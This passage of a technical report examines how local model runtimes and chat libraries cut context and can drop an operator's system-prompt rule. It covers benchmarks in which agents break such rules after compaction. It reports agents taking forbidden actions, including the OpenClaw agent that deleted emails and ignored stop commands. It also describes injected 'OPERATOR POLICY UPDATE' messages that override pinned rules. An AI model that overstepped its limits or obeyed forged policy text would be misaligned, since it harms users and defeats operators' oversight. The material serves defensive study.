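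A negative value protects the whole prompt. In the same example, the runner would delete 748 tokens of the model's early reasoning and keep both the rule and the log. But if the prompt is longer than the window, a negative value makes the cut remove tokens near the end of the prompt, where the user's latest question usually is. Given a prompt of 4,339 tokens and a window of 4,096, the runner would keep the first 4,095 tokens and the last one, and drop the 243 in between.

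If chatPrompt has already dropped the system prompt from a two-message request, no value of num_keep can preserve it. Setting num_keep to 600 would then protect the first 600 tokens of the user's error log instead.

The option is also hard to find. The 2025 *api* page lists it among the options a client can send, but Ollama's April 2026 API specification leaves it out, though it describes the options for window size and reply length.

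### The default window

How soon any of this matters depends on the size of the window, and Ollama's default has grown considerably. It was 2,048 tokens until version 0.6.7 doubled it to 4,096. At 2,048, the help desk had room for two median exchanges. Ollama now chooses the window by the memory on the graphics card, according to its page on Ollama's context length:

| Graphics memory | Default window |
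|---|---|
| Under 24 GiB | 4k tokens |
| 24 to 48 GiB | 32k tokens |
| 48 GiB or more | 256k tokens |

Ollama's official documentation is inconsistent about the default context length. One page bases it on graphics memory, but in May 2026 the FAQ still gave it as 4,096 tokens without mentioning graphics memory. Both pages are correct for most gaming cards, which have less than 24 GiB.

The page with the table recommends at least 64,000 tokens for web search, agents and coding tools, so a typical home machine starts with a window about a sixteenth that size. Ollama's *Commit graph* shows that on 27 March 2026 the developers added a warning for anyone who launched such a tool with a local model and a window below 64k, then removed it the next day. For one family of models, gpt-oss, Ollama has enforced a minimum of 8,192 tokens since August 2025, silently raising any lower setting.

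Operators can set the size of the context window for the whole server with the variable `OLLAMA_CONTEXT_LENGTH` or for a single request with the option `num_ctx`. The command `ollama ps` shows the size in effect.

### Two switches, and a different server underneath

In October 2025, Ollama added two fields to chat and generate requests, `truncate` and `shift`, that let clients turn the shortening off. With `truncate` on, Ollama shortens the history when the prompt is too long. With `shift` on, it shifts the context when the window fills up instead of returning an error. A client that sets both to false should get either an answer written with the complete system prompt or an error. llama.cpp's server now behaves this way by default.

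The *api* page doesn't give the defaults for these fields. Most likely a request that leaves them out gets the old behaviour, since a sudden change would have broken existing clients. The April 2026 specification mentions neither field for chat and generate requests. It describes `truncate` only for embedding requests, which turn a text into a list of numbers for searching. Those requests cut the text by default and return an error if `truncate` is false. Someone who read only the specification would conclude that chat requests have no such option.

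Until 2026, Ollama used its own code for cutting and shifting, so it was unaffected when llama.cpp's developers turned context shift off in August 2025. Ollama's developers then replaced that part of the program. Ollama (2026), the package page for version 0.30.8 from June, describes a file that runs llama.cpp's server as a separate process. *Ollama v0.30.0リリース*, a Japanese news item, dates the change to version 0.30.0. The notes for a test version of Ollama show that by July the developers were removing code the change had left unused.

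llama.cpp's server returns an error when a prompt is too long. If chatPrompt can't make a prompt fit, the new arrangement should therefore produce that error, where the old runner would have cut the system prompt and continued. For the next release, PulseAugur's *Ollama Releases v0.30.9 with Architecture Support and Bug Fixes* also lists a new error check for messages that exceed the context window.

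The same release fixed a fault that made coding agents stop after a single token. The notes don't explain the cause, but this is what you would expect if Ollama had filled the window with the prompt and the server, with shifting off, had no room for a reply. A test version before the release changed context shift to "allow shiftable prompts", so the developers seem to have dealt with the lack of room at least partly by allowing shifts again. Because a shift can delete the system prompt, reserving space for the reply when chatPrompt trims the history would have been safer for operators' rules.

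Context shift was still a setting in November 2026. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the official notes, states that changing this setting no longer reloads the model in version 0.40.17. The notes also mention a separate runner for Apple computers but don't describe what it does when the context window is full.

### Which requests Ollama still shortens silently

Since version 0.40.16, released on 9 November 2026, the `/v1/responses` endpoint no longer truncates silently by default. This endpoint imitates an OpenAI interface so that programs written for OpenAI's models can use local ones. According to the release notes, it now respects the truncation setting in the request. Neither these notes nor those for 0.40.17 list the same change for any other endpoint.

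| Endpoint | Overlong request by default, as of version 0.40.17 |
|---|---|
| `/v1/responses` | No silent truncation |
| `/api/chat` | Very probably drops old messages silently, unless the client sets `truncate` to false |
| `/v1/chat/completions` | Probably the same as `/api/chat` |
| `/api/generate` | Unclear: a cut near the start of the prompt, or an error |

The evidence for `/api/chat` is indirect but fairly strong. FAUN.dev's 2026 course page describes silent message dropping as current behaviour, names the same source file, and mentions an open request to turn the debug message into a visible warning. The wording of the November note also implies that silent truncation was normal until then. Many programs use `/v1/chat/completions`, an older interface also copied from OpenAI.

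An operator with an important rule should assume that Ollama will shorten a chat without warning unless the client turns this off. Someone who writes their own client can set `truncate` and `shift` to false and show the user the error. An operator who installs a ready-made chat program can do this only if the program has a setting for it, and many such programs also trim the conversation themselves before sending it to Ollama.

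## LM Studio and other clients: who decides what is cut

The client is often the first program to shorten a conversation, because it chooses which messages to send. The help desk's password rule therefore reaches the model only if neither the client nor the runtime cuts it. The program that assumes the smaller context window usually cuts first.

### LM Studio's three settings

LM Studio is a desktop program with its own chat window and a server that other clients can use. The user sets the size of the context window when loading a model, and the window holds both prompts and responses, according to LM Studio's *llm load model config*. LM Studio's developer reference page *LLMPredictionConfigInput* lists three policies for a conversation that outgrows the window.

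With `stopAtLimit`, LM Studio ends the reply and removes nothing, so the system prompt stays intact. The client receives the stop reason `contextLengthReached`. A reply that hits the client's own length limit gets a different stop reason, so the two cases are easier to tell apart than in llama.cpp.

With `truncateMiddle`, LM Studio keeps the system prompt and the first user message and cuts from the middle of the conversation. It is the only one of the three policies documented to keep the operator's instructions. If an employee opens the chat with a 3,000-token error log, though, the log and the system prompt take up 3,600 of the 4,096 tokens for the rest of the chat. If the employee opens with "all administrator accounts here are test accounts", that claim stays in context with the rule it undermines.

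With `rollingWindow`, LM Studio truncates past messages to keep a moving window of text. The description doesn't mention an exception for the system prompt. If the policy treats the system prompt like any other old message, the password rule is among the first text removed.

Some evidence suggests that LM Studio protects the start of the prompt in at least some configurations. In the forum post *Obsidian Copilot*, a user of a note-taking program connected to LM Studio describes an error that appeared after a few successful prompts. According to LM Studio's console, the number of tokens to keep from the initial prompt was greater than the context length. This sounds like llama.cpp's `--keep` option with a value too large for the context window. The note-taking program showed only "no status code or body", and the user wondered whether a cache needed clearing.

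The reference page gives no default policy, so an operator who relies on a rule in the system prompt should set one explicitly.

### Libraries that trim before sending

Many clients use a library to manage the conversation. kani's *Build the Chat Prompt* describes the method of kani, a Python library for chat programs. It first includes the system prompt and any other messages the developer has pinned, then adds as many recent messages as fit. The limit is:

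room for the prompt = context window − tokens reserved for the reply

This reservation makes it much less likely that the context will shift mid-answer, as happens in long Ollama chats. If the help desk reserves 561 tokens, the median reply length in *ThoughtTrace*, its prompts stay below 3,535 tokens and a reply of median length fits.

Developers can replace kani's method with their own. The documentation gives an example that keeps only the last four messages. In the sample chat, a user named Andrew gives his name, asks two other questions, and then finds that the model can no longer tell him his name. If the latest message doesn't fit beside the system prompt, the code returns the system prompt alone, which is the opposite of what Ollama 0.5.13 does. The model then can't give the employee a useful answer, but this is safer than sending it the request without the operator's rules.

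LangChain, a widely used library for building programs on language models, has less cautious defaults. Its trimming function keeps the most recent messages up to a limit that the developer sets. The `include_system` option keeps the system message as well, but it defaults to false, according to LangChain's *trim_messages*. If a developer passes the whole conversation to this function and sets only the limit and the token-counting method, the function will drop the system prompt once the chat exceeds the limit. LangChain describes its own example as keeping the system message, so developers who copy it should keep theirs.

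Even when switched on, `include_system` protects only a system message in first position, so a reminder of the password rule placed later in the conversation can still be cut. Another option, `start_on`, makes the trimmed history begin with a chosen type of message, such as a user message. It discards everything before that message, and keeps the system prompt only if `include_system` is on. As documented, using `start_on` alone would remove the system prompt even from a short chat. An operator would probably notice this in testing, because the rule would never work.

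A client can easily avoid cutting the system prompt by storing it separately and adding it after trimming. The library described in TanStack's *Compaction* keeps the prompt apart from the messages, so shortening the history can't remove it.

Chrome gives web pages access to a language model. According to Chrome for Developers' *Session compacting with the Prompt API* (2026), the browser makes room by removing the oldest pairs of prompts and responses, but never the `initialPrompts` that the page supplied when it created the session. It notifies the page when it starts removing text. If a new prompt wouldn't fit even with the whole history removed, the browser rejects the prompt and removes nothing.

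The same guide recommends a form of compaction that can undo this protection. Its sample code summarises each message in the stored history, whatever its role, then destroys the session and starts a new one with only the summaries as `initialPrompts`. If the history includes the system prompt, the new session will probably contain a short summary of it. If not, the new session has no system prompt. The browser then protects whatever is left, perhaps a version of the password rule without its exception. A developer can prevent this by putting the original system prompt at the start of the new `initialPrompts`. The guide shows how to exempt code samples from summarising, but gives no such example for operator instructions.

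Finished chat programs differ in how much of this they show the user. Jan, a desktop program, displays an error when the conversation is too long and offers a "Truncate Input" button. twoco, in *bug*, reports that in version 0.6.9 the button only brought the error back, and asks whether Jan or llama.cpp's server should truncate the input. The university chat service described in Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction* leaves compaction off by default. Once a user turns it on, the service can grey out the summarised messages, and the user can open and edit the summary. These features make a lost exception easier to spot, but editing would also let a help-desk employee write a false permission into the summary, so an operator shouldn't treat it as a trusted record.

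### The client expects one window and the runtime allocates another

A client applies its trimming policy only when it calculates that the context window is nearly full. If its figure for the window size is too high, it sends everything and the runtime does the cutting.

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, used to assume a context window of 128,000 tokens for every model it found in Ollama. According to a comment in OpenClaw's *fix(ollama): unify context window handling across discovery, merge, and OpenAI-compat transport*, Ollama defaults to 4,096 tokens when a client uses its OpenAI-compatible interface.

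Nous Research's *context compression and caching* describes a rule in the company's Hermes Agent that always preserves the system prompt and the first exchange, and starts compacting at half the context window. But when a local server didn't report its window, the program silently assumed 2 million tokens (dusterbloom, 2026, *feat*), so compaction would start at about a million. With a 4,096-token window, the runtime would have started cutting text long before that, and the rule protecting the system prompt would never have run. A change merged in March 2026 makes the program query local servers for the actual size.

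A client's context window setting may never reach the runtime. *Qwen-Code* (2026), a blog post about a coding assistant, describes a client configured to request 262,144 tokens through `num_ctx`. Ollama loaded the model with 32,768 and returned no error. The post attributes this to Ollama's OpenAI-compatible endpoint, which forwards only the parameters that OpenAI's interface defines and drops `num_ctx`.

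The OpenClaw change is meant to get around this by putting `num_ctx` inside an `options` object in each request, where the blog post says it belongs. OpenClaw's tests check that the number gets into the request, but they don't run Ollama to check that it uses the number. The blog post recommends the more dependable method of writing `num_ctx` into a Modelfile (Ollama's text file of model settings), creating a new model from it, and checking the result with `ollama ps`.

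Choosing the right context length is also difficult. OpenClaw now gets each model's context length from Ollama, but it reads the maximum from the model's description, which can be far more than the machine has room for. The code editor Zed had a related problem. MarekMalevic's *Prefer Ollama configured model context length over model architecture context length* corrected the editor to use a configured `num_ctx` when there is one. In the test, the configured value is 32,768 and the model's maximum is 131,072. If the operator hasn't configured a value, the corrected code still uses the maximum, which is right only if Ollama allocates that much.

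Chan, in *Continue.dev + LM Studio 2026*, warns that LM Studio defaults to a context length of 4,096 tokens and that the user has to raise this before loading the model. Otherwise, Chan writes, the coding assistant Continue.dev silently gives the model 20% of the context it requested. A client can check the loaded model's context length with the function described in LM Studio's *get context length*.

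The opposite mistake, underestimating the window, does less damage. The client cuts text too early and wastes some memory, but its own policy still determines what is cut. If that policy pins the system prompt, the operator's rule stays in the context.

### Why a client's token count can be too low

A client that has the correct context length can still exceed it, because it usually counts the tokens in the messages before the runtime turns them into a prompt. Llama 3's chat template adds about five marker tokens per message, or about 60 for a request with 12 messages.

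Tool definitions add much more. In an example in FAUN.dev's *The Context Window*, the definition of a single weather tool takes about 110 tokens, compared with 40 for the system prompt. Suppose the help desk has ten tools of that size and its client trims the text of the messages to 3,535 tokens. The tools add 1,100 tokens and the template about 60, so the runtime receives nearly 4,700. The trimming was meant to leave 561 tokens for the reply, but the prompt is already about 600 tokens too long for the context window.

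LM Studio's *Context Compactor*, a plugin that summarises older messages, measures only the conversation and misses the tool definitions, which LM Studio adds later. Its documentation warns users about this. By default, the plugin starts compacting at 60% of the window, which leaves some room for the definitions. LM Studio also warns that some tool servers built for large commercial models use so many tokens that they frequently overflow a local model's context.

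How a client measures length also matters. By default, TanStack estimates tokens by dividing the number of characters by four, which works for ordinary English but can be far off for error logs. It would count an 8,000-character log as 2,000 tokens, but if the log's timestamps and codes average 2.5 characters per token, the real count is 3,200. Counting messages is even worse. An earlier version of the Context Compactor plugin kept the last eight messages, which could contain 60,000 tokens of program code.

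*Context compression* describes a safer approach used by LocalAI, another program for running local models. LocalAI deliberately makes a high estimate of a chat's length from the number of bytes, and includes the tool definitions and the maximum reply length. As a result, it sometimes compacts a chat that would have fitted.

Hermes Agent starts from the token counts that the server reported for the last request and, according to Nous Research, estimates only the messages added since. This works well if the server processes everything it receives. If Ollama has already dropped old messages, its count covers only the shortened prompt. On the help desk, that count would level off below 4,096 however long the stored conversation grew, so a client working with a 128,000-token limit would never start its own compaction.

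The client's record of the system prompt can also be wrong. Until version 0.3.35 fixed these bugs, LM Studio kept sending a default system prompt after the user cleared the field, miscounted tokens in that case, and exported chats without the correct system prompt (LM Studio, 2025). An operator who used an exported chat to investigate a wrong password reset might have been reading instructions that the model never received.

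### A 6,000-token conversation under nine policies

Suppose an employee reopens a help-desk chat that began on a machine with a larger context window. The client holds the 600-token system prompt, nine exchanges of median length and a new 234-token message, for a total of 6,000 tokens. The model's window is now 4,096 tokens.

The entries in the table come from documentation and code, not measurements. They ignore template markers and tool definitions, and assume that the kani and LangChain developers reserve 561 tokens for the reply. In every case where the model answers, it also receives the new message.

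| Policy | What remains of the system prompt | What remains of the earlier dialogue | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Studio, `stopAtLimit` | All of it | All of it, but probably no answer | The client, through a stop reason or an error |
| LM Studio, `truncateMiddle` | All of it | The first question and up to five recent exchanges | No documented notice |
| LM Studio, `rollingWindow` | Uncertain, and nothing if the oldest text goes first | Five or six recent exchanges | No documented notice |
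| kani, default | All of it | Four recent exchanges | No documented notice |
| LangChain, default | Nothing | Five recent exchanges | No documented notice |
| LangChain, `include_system` on | All of it | Four recent exchanges | No documented notice |
| Chrome for Developers, automatic removal | All of it, if supplied in `initialPrompts` | Five recent exchanges | The web page, through an event |
| No client trimming, llama.cpp since October 2025 | All of it | All of it, but no answer | The client, through an error |
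| No client trimming, Ollama 0.5.13 defaults | All of it for the first 392 tokens of the reply, then almost nothing | Five recent exchanges until then | Only someone reading the debug log |

As the two LangChain rows show, turning on `include_system` keeps all 600 tokens of the operator's instructions and drops only one more old exchange. This is an easy choice for a help desk that can reset passwords, but the developer has to know that the option exists.

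A runtime that rejects overlong requests can't protect operator instructions that the client has already cut. With LangChain's defaults, the trimmed request is 3,104 tokens. llama.cpp's server would accept it and generate a complete answer with no error, and the "truncated" field would be false because the server had cut nothing.

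## ConstraintRot: measuring what happens when a rule is dropped

Once a client has cut the operator's rule and the runtime has accepted the shortened request, the help-desk model might still decline to reset an administrator's password because the request looks risky, or it might reset it. ConstraintRot, a benchmark published in June 2026, tests this with seven models working as agents, meaning that they can act by calling tools. None of them broke a rule that was still in the context. After one compaction, they broke the rule in 30% of runs.

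### How a run works

Each run is a scripted conversation:

1. An early message states a rule about what the agent may do.
2. Filler turns make the conversation long.
3. A program compacts the history. In some control runs it leaves the history alone.
4. The user asks for something that breaks the rule.

A scoring program then checks the model's tool call without running the tool. If the rule forbids emailing outsiders and the model calls the email tool with an outside address, the run counts as a violation. This scoring method suits the help desk, where the damage would come from the password tool.

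Five of the nine tasks test soft rules. The other four test hard norms, which are prohibitions that a model tends to respect from training even when no prompt states them. Some tasks also had permitted versions, which suggest what the rules covered: the agent may email someone inside the company, buy something below a spending limit, deploy software to an approved region or run a read-only query on a live database.

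The study ran 1,323 episodes. Each model ran every task three times in each of seven conditions, giving 27 episodes per model per condition.

| What the model had in context when the user asked | Violations |
|---|---|
| The full conversation, with the rule | 0% |
| A compacted conversation | 30% |
| A compacted conversation in which the rule survived | 0% |
| A compacted conversation in which the rule was missing | 38% |
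| A conversation that never contained the rule | 47% |

The last row shows how often these models take the prohibited action when they were never given the rule. A single compaction increased this behavior nearly two thirds as much as never stating the rule. If the 30% and 38% figures cover the same episodes, the rule was missing from about four in five compacted conversations.

After one compaction, violation rates ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for the worst model, with Gemini-3.5-flash at 4% and Claude-Sonnet-4.6 at 19%. The effect also appeared in Chinese and Spanish, where violation rates rose by 42 and 22 percentage points.

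The missing rule is very probably what causes the violations, and shortening the conversation does little harm on its own. Comparing conversations that kept the rule with those that lost it doesn't prove much by itself, because models that write careful summaries may also refuse more readily. But the study also put the rule back into the compacted conversations, and violations fell to 0% for all seven models. A later experiment in *The Missing Boundary* (2026) likewise found that compaction led to unsafe actions only when it left out the constraints.

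### Soft rules and hard norms

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for soft rules and by 6 for hard norms. These figures are consistent with the overall result, since five soft tasks at 50% and four hard ones at 6% average about 30%.

The model also learns hard norms in training, which compaction doesn't affect. A soft rule is only in the context, so once compaction removes it, the model treats a request the rule covered as ordinary work.

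This gap can mislead an operator who tests a long conversation. Suppose the help desk's system prompt also forbids helping anyone spy on a colleague. The operator fills the context window, asks for help with spying, gets a refusal and concludes that the instructions still hold. But the model might have refused without any instructions. A request to reset an administrator's password would have been a better test, because only the prompt forbids it.

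The study suggests that safety benchmarks have missed the problem for the same reason, as they mostly test hard norms.

### Where the rule sits and what the software keeps

The study compared four ways of shortening a conversation:

| Method | What it keeps | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Recency truncation | The newest messages | 38% |
| Hierarchical compaction | Condensed versions of older text, made in stages | 36% |
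| Summary by a language model | One summary of the older text | 26% |
| Head and tail | The oldest turn and the newest ones | 0% |

Recency truncation always removes an early rule, so it makes sense that its rate matches the 38% for compacted conversations without the rule. Summaries do somewhat better because some of them mention the rule. Keeping the head and tail works because the rule was in the oldest turn. If the user had stated it in the third message, this method could have dropped it.

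Another test varied how the rule reached the model. Compaction added no violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved. It raised the violation rate by 33 to 50 percentage points when the rule arrived another way, such as through a stored memory, a tool's output or a chat message.

Operators of local models need the software to preserve the system message. The "system" role alone doesn't protect a message, and several of the programs covered earlier remove system messages along with the others. Their settings roughly match the test conditions as follows.

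| Program and setting | Nearest test condition | Violations in that condition |
|---|---|---|
| kani's default, LangChain with `include_system` on, Chrome with the rule in `initialPrompts` | Rule in a preserved system message | No increase |
| llama.cpp before October 2025, shift on, `--keep 600` | Head and tail | 0% |
| LangChain's default trimming, llama.cpp before October 2025 with shift on and `--keep 0` | Recency truncation | 38% |
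| Chrome's sample code for summarising a session, if the history includes the system prompt | Summary by a language model | 26% |

If an operator's software belongs in the first row, the rule will be in context when the model decides, provided the runtime doesn't cut it afterwards. The 38% in the third row averages over soft rules and hard norms, so the rate for a soft rule, such as the one about passwords, would probably be higher.

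Ollama 0.5.13 falls between these rows because its chatPrompt function normally preserves system messages but can drop the only one when a new chat opens with a very long message. ConstraintRot doesn't cover a context shift in the middle of a reply, because in its tests the rule was already gone when the model started to answer.

### Tests with AutoGen, LangMem and other frameworks

The study repeated the test with published tools for building agents, 20 runs at a time.

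| Component | How it shortens the history | Model | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen's `BufferedChatCompletionContext` | Keeps the newest messages | DeepSeek-V4 | 100% |
| LangMem's `SummarizationNode` | Summarises | DeepSeek-V4 | 95% |
| LangMem's `SummarizationNode` | Summarises | GLM-5.1 | 70% |
| LangGraph with a summarising step | Summarises | DeepSeek-V4 | 65% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Receives a summary made elsewhere | DeepSeek-V4 | 35% |

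The 100% for AutoGen applies when a developer puts the operator's rule among the ordinary messages in the conversation history. The sample code in Microsoft's *Model Context*, part of AutoGen's documentation, keeps system messages in a separate list and puts them before the buffered messages in every request, so the operator's instructions survive even though the buffer holds only five messages. According to LangChain's *Short Term Memory API Reference*, LangMem also leaves the system message out of the text it summarises.

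GLM-5.1's violation rate was 0% with the benchmark's own summarising method and 70% with LangMem's. The model was the same, so the difference probably comes from the instructions for the summary or the space allowed for it. By default, LangMem budgets 256 tokens for a summary, though LangChain notes that the developer has to enforce this limit separately. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that summarised rules well in one program will do so in another.

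Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, tested AutoGen independently and reached a similar conclusion about where to put rules. The study replayed 1,672 snapshots from customer-service conversations, with the rule either in a protected system message or in an early message of the history. It varied the pressure on the context, defined as

pressure = tokens of ordinary conversation / tokens of room for it

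The protected rule survived at every pressure. When the rule was in the history, the message buffer lost it in most cases at all pressures, and a token limit removed it at pressures of 0.75 and above. Keeping the head and tail preserved it in 43% of cases at a pressure of 0.5 and in none at 3. This is much worse than ConstraintRot's 0% violations might suggest, so an operator should check how much text the "head" includes.

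The original conversations never got above a pressure of 0.044, so Santos-Grueiro had to shrink the budget artificially to overflow it. The help desk overflows its budget without that change. If it reserves 561 tokens for a reply, it has 2,935 left for conversation, and the seventh request contains 3,457, which is a pressure of about 1.2.

Santos-Grueiro also ran 90 behaviour tests with five models and found no unsafe actions, even where the rule was missing or damaged. The final requests in those tests were neutral and didn't call for the forbidden action, whereas a ConstraintRot user asks for it directly, so the two results need not conflict. A help desk without its password rule can likewise work safely for weeks until somebody asks about an administrator account.

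### Who writes the summary

In one experiment, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. Each percentage below comes from 15 runs of the soft-rule tasks.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The study concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent. The claim about the summariser is well supported. With GLM's summaries, no agent broke the rule in more than two of 15 runs. Claude broke it in seven runs when it worked from its own summaries and in one when it worked from GLM's.

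The second half goes too far. When both models worked from DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 14 runs and Claude in five, a large difference even for such small samples. A more cautious agent does less damage after the rule is gone, but it has to guess what the operator wanted, and Claude still guessed wrong in a third of these runs.

On a home or office machine, the same model often has to write the summaries too, because the graphics card has no room for a second one. If there is room, operators may want to use a small model for the summaries. Microsoft's *Compaction*, the guide to the company's newer Agent Framework, recommends a smaller summariser to reduce costs "while maintaining summary quality". Because that framework always preserves system messages, this is fairly safe for operator rules placed there, but riskier for rules that exist only in the conversation.

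The claim about quality also has some evidence against it. In *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), an agent solved 53.3% of programming tasks when it wrote its own summaries, 37.3% when Qwen3.5-9B wrote them, and 28.0% when Gemma-4-12B did. The experiment had only 25 tasks and didn't measure rules. Still, a summariser that leaves out what the agent needs will probably leave out some prohibitions too.

The ConstraintRot study also showed that someone who can place text in the conversation, such as in a document the agent reads, can make a summariser more likely to omit the rule.

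### Summaries of summaries

In a long chat, a program compacts the conversation more than once, and each new summary replaces the last. Violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. That is higher than the 47% for conversations that never contained a rule, so this test must have used a more vulnerable mix of tasks or models than the main one, which makes the increase more informative than the exact level.

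An increase is to be expected, because a later summary can't restore a rule that an earlier one left out. If a summariser keeps the rule nine times out of ten, the rule would be missing from about 34% of chats after four rounds (1 − 0.9⁴).

With a small window, a chat reaches its fourth round of compaction quickly. Suppose the help desk reserves 561 tokens for each reply and replaces all earlier exchanges with a 256-token summary whenever the prompt no longer fits. If messages are of median length, the small window requires compaction before the 7th, 12th, 17th and 22nd exchanges. With a window of 32,768 tokens, the first compaction comes before the 57th exchange. An employee who keeps one chat open all day could easily go through four rounds on the smaller machine and none on the larger.

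If the client keeps the system prompt outside the summary, these rounds can't remove the operator's rule. They can still gradually remove any rule added later, such as a supervisor's message that nobody should touch the payroll accounts until Friday.

### Pinning the rule

The study's remedy is pinning, which exempts the rule from compaction and requires no extra model training. The program copies the rule into a protected buffer and adds it back to the context word for word after every compaction. It also checks that the resulting context still contains the rule's meaning.

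Pinning reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and all four methods of shortening the history. The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens, or roughly 1% of the help desk's context window. Clients such as kani can already do basic pinning.

A pinned rule could make an agent too cautious, so the study also tested requests that the rules allowed. Over 84 runs, agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of these requests. When the rule stayed in its original place in the full conversation, they completed 90% and refused the rest. Perhaps separating the rule from the chat makes it clearer where the prohibition ends. The results show no sign that pinning makes agents less useful.

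The study compared pinning with two alternatives on the soft-rule tasks, using three models. Without protection, the violation rate after compaction was 40%. Preserving the system message reduced it to 0%, as did pinning. With a prompt that told the model to treat outside text as untrusted data, the rate was 43%. That prompt may help against malicious documents, but it can't restore a rule that the summary left out.

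Pinning is less reliable when text in the conversation claims to come from the operator. The researchers inserted a message into the recent part of the conversation that the program doesn't summarise. It was headed "OPERATOR POLICY UPDATE" and said that it replaced the pinned policies. Violations rose from 0% to 17%. When the researchers labelled the pinned rule as coming from the operator and not open to change by anything in the conversation, the rate was 10%. With 60 runs in each condition, the difference is only four violations (ten versus six), so the label may have helped less than it appears to.

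Both texts reach the model in the same sequence of tokens, so the model can't identify with certainty which one the operator wrote. The study therefore calls for a trusted channel outside the text. On the help desk, this could be as simple as an administration page where the operator edits the pinned rules. But the model can still act on a forged announcement in the chat, so an operator who needs certainty must have software block the resulting tool call.

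In another test, a tool's output included a notice that the policy no longer applied. After the notice went through the summariser, violations occurred in only 2% of runs. There were none when the rule was pinned among 15 irrelevant ones, so an operator can probably pin a short list of rules without weakening the important one, at least with models like those in the study.

Pinning also requires a rule that someone can quote, such as "Never reset an administrator's password", which is easy to copy into a buffer. An understanding that develops over several messages, such as a preference for asking before doing anything expensive, is harder to extract, and the study doesn't cover it.

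### What carries over to a small local model

The study used models served over the internet, and the four named here are unlikely to run on an office machine like the help desk's. Its samples are also small, with 27 runs per model and condition. A result of 0% could reflect a true rate of about 10%, and the highest result, 59%, could reflect anything from about 41% to 75%. These ranges should be even wider if three runs of the same task tend to give similar results. The pooled results are more precise, but they average over models that behave very differently.

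The results about what software keeps should carry over fully to larger models, because they don't depend on the model. A program that keeps only recent messages deletes an early rule, and one that preserves the system message keeps it in the prompt, whether the model has 8 billion parameters or a hundred times as many.

The large effect on soft rules should also carry over to small models, since they have no more access to a missing company policy than large ones do. The violation rate will depend on the request, and for the help desk it could well exceed 50%, because the assistant's job is to reset passwords. A weak model might also appear more compliant than it is in a test like this, because a garbled tool call doesn't count as a violation.

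The small effect on hard norms is less certain. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tested models without a company's policy in the prompt, and models from OpenAI and Meta rejected more of the prohibited requests than qwen3-32b did. Putting the policy back improved qwen3-32b the most. An operator whose model has weak built-in refusals therefore depends on the prompt for some prohibitions that other models would follow without it.

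The exact rates at which summaries lose rules won't carry over to other setups. The study deliberately gave its summarisers little space, and rule loss and violations generally grew as that space shrank. Agents with much larger windows lose fewer rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that the first summary dropped about a third of a task's rules. For a home machine, though, the tight budget makes the test more realistic. The 47 tokens of pinned text took up a few percent of the budget that forced compaction, so that budget was probably one or two thousand tokens, even less than the help desk has.

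*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, as summarisers of conversations of about 100,000 tokens. The models' summaries kept between 1% and 13% of the users' rules. Retention was much better for shorter conversations and reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one set. This is encouraging for anyone with a small window, although frequent compaction would reduce that advantage.

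The 0% finding with the rule in view needs the most caution. In *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B had to decide whether to step in on a public forum. It followed one policy that required it to do nothing in none of 10,000 runs. It followed a second do-nothing policy 94% of the time and did not fail this way on policies that told it to act. This result covers one version of one model on one kind of task, but "never for an administrator account" is also an instruction not to act, and the help desk runs a model of the same size.

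Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they left a user's rule at the start of an uncompacted conversation. Qwen3-30B-A3B chose the compliant answer in 45.7% of cases with the rule and in 44.5% without it. It did so in 99.9% of cases when the rule came right before the question, after a compacted history. The help desk's conversations are far shorter, so an early rule should have more influence there. But pinning guarantees only that the text is present, and a small model may need it close to the latest message. In Ollama 0.5.13, the safest place to repeat the rule is inside the latest user message, which chatPrompt always keeps, although the model may then give it only as much authority as a user's instruction.

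## Later studies of agents whose rules were summarised away

ConstraintRot, the benchmark from *Governance Decay* (2026), used scripted conversations and gave its summarisers very little space. Three studies from August to October 2026 tested other jobs, such as clearing out a mailbox, recovering a failed server and writing a program over several hours. Two of them measured how often summaries drop rules, and both found it common. Agents then broke a missing rule in anywhere from almost none to 87% of runs, and the rate seems to depend mainly on whether the task leads the agent to the forbidden action.

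### The OpenClaw inbox incident

The best-known report of a lost instruction comes from Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026, Yue asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. In posts quoted by Willison (2026), Yue explained that the same request had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

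A screenshot shows Yue telling the agent three times to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it went on running commands. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer to end the processes. Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes a reported attempt to delete them. A researcher quoted by Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, spoke of the entire inbox.

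The explanation comes from Yue, and nobody appears to have published the summary, which would show whether the instruction was missing. When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something, and called this "the part I haven't figured out yet". The agent later admitted breaking the instruction, but a model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence about the cause. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the messages telling it to stop, since they were the newest text in the conversation, if they reached the model at all.

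Yue had given the instruction in the chat. It would have been more likely to stay in the agent's context if it had been in the memory file or the system prompt. Text in the memory file survives compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, and agents normally put their system prompt in front of every model call, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes.

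### The same task with 460 emails

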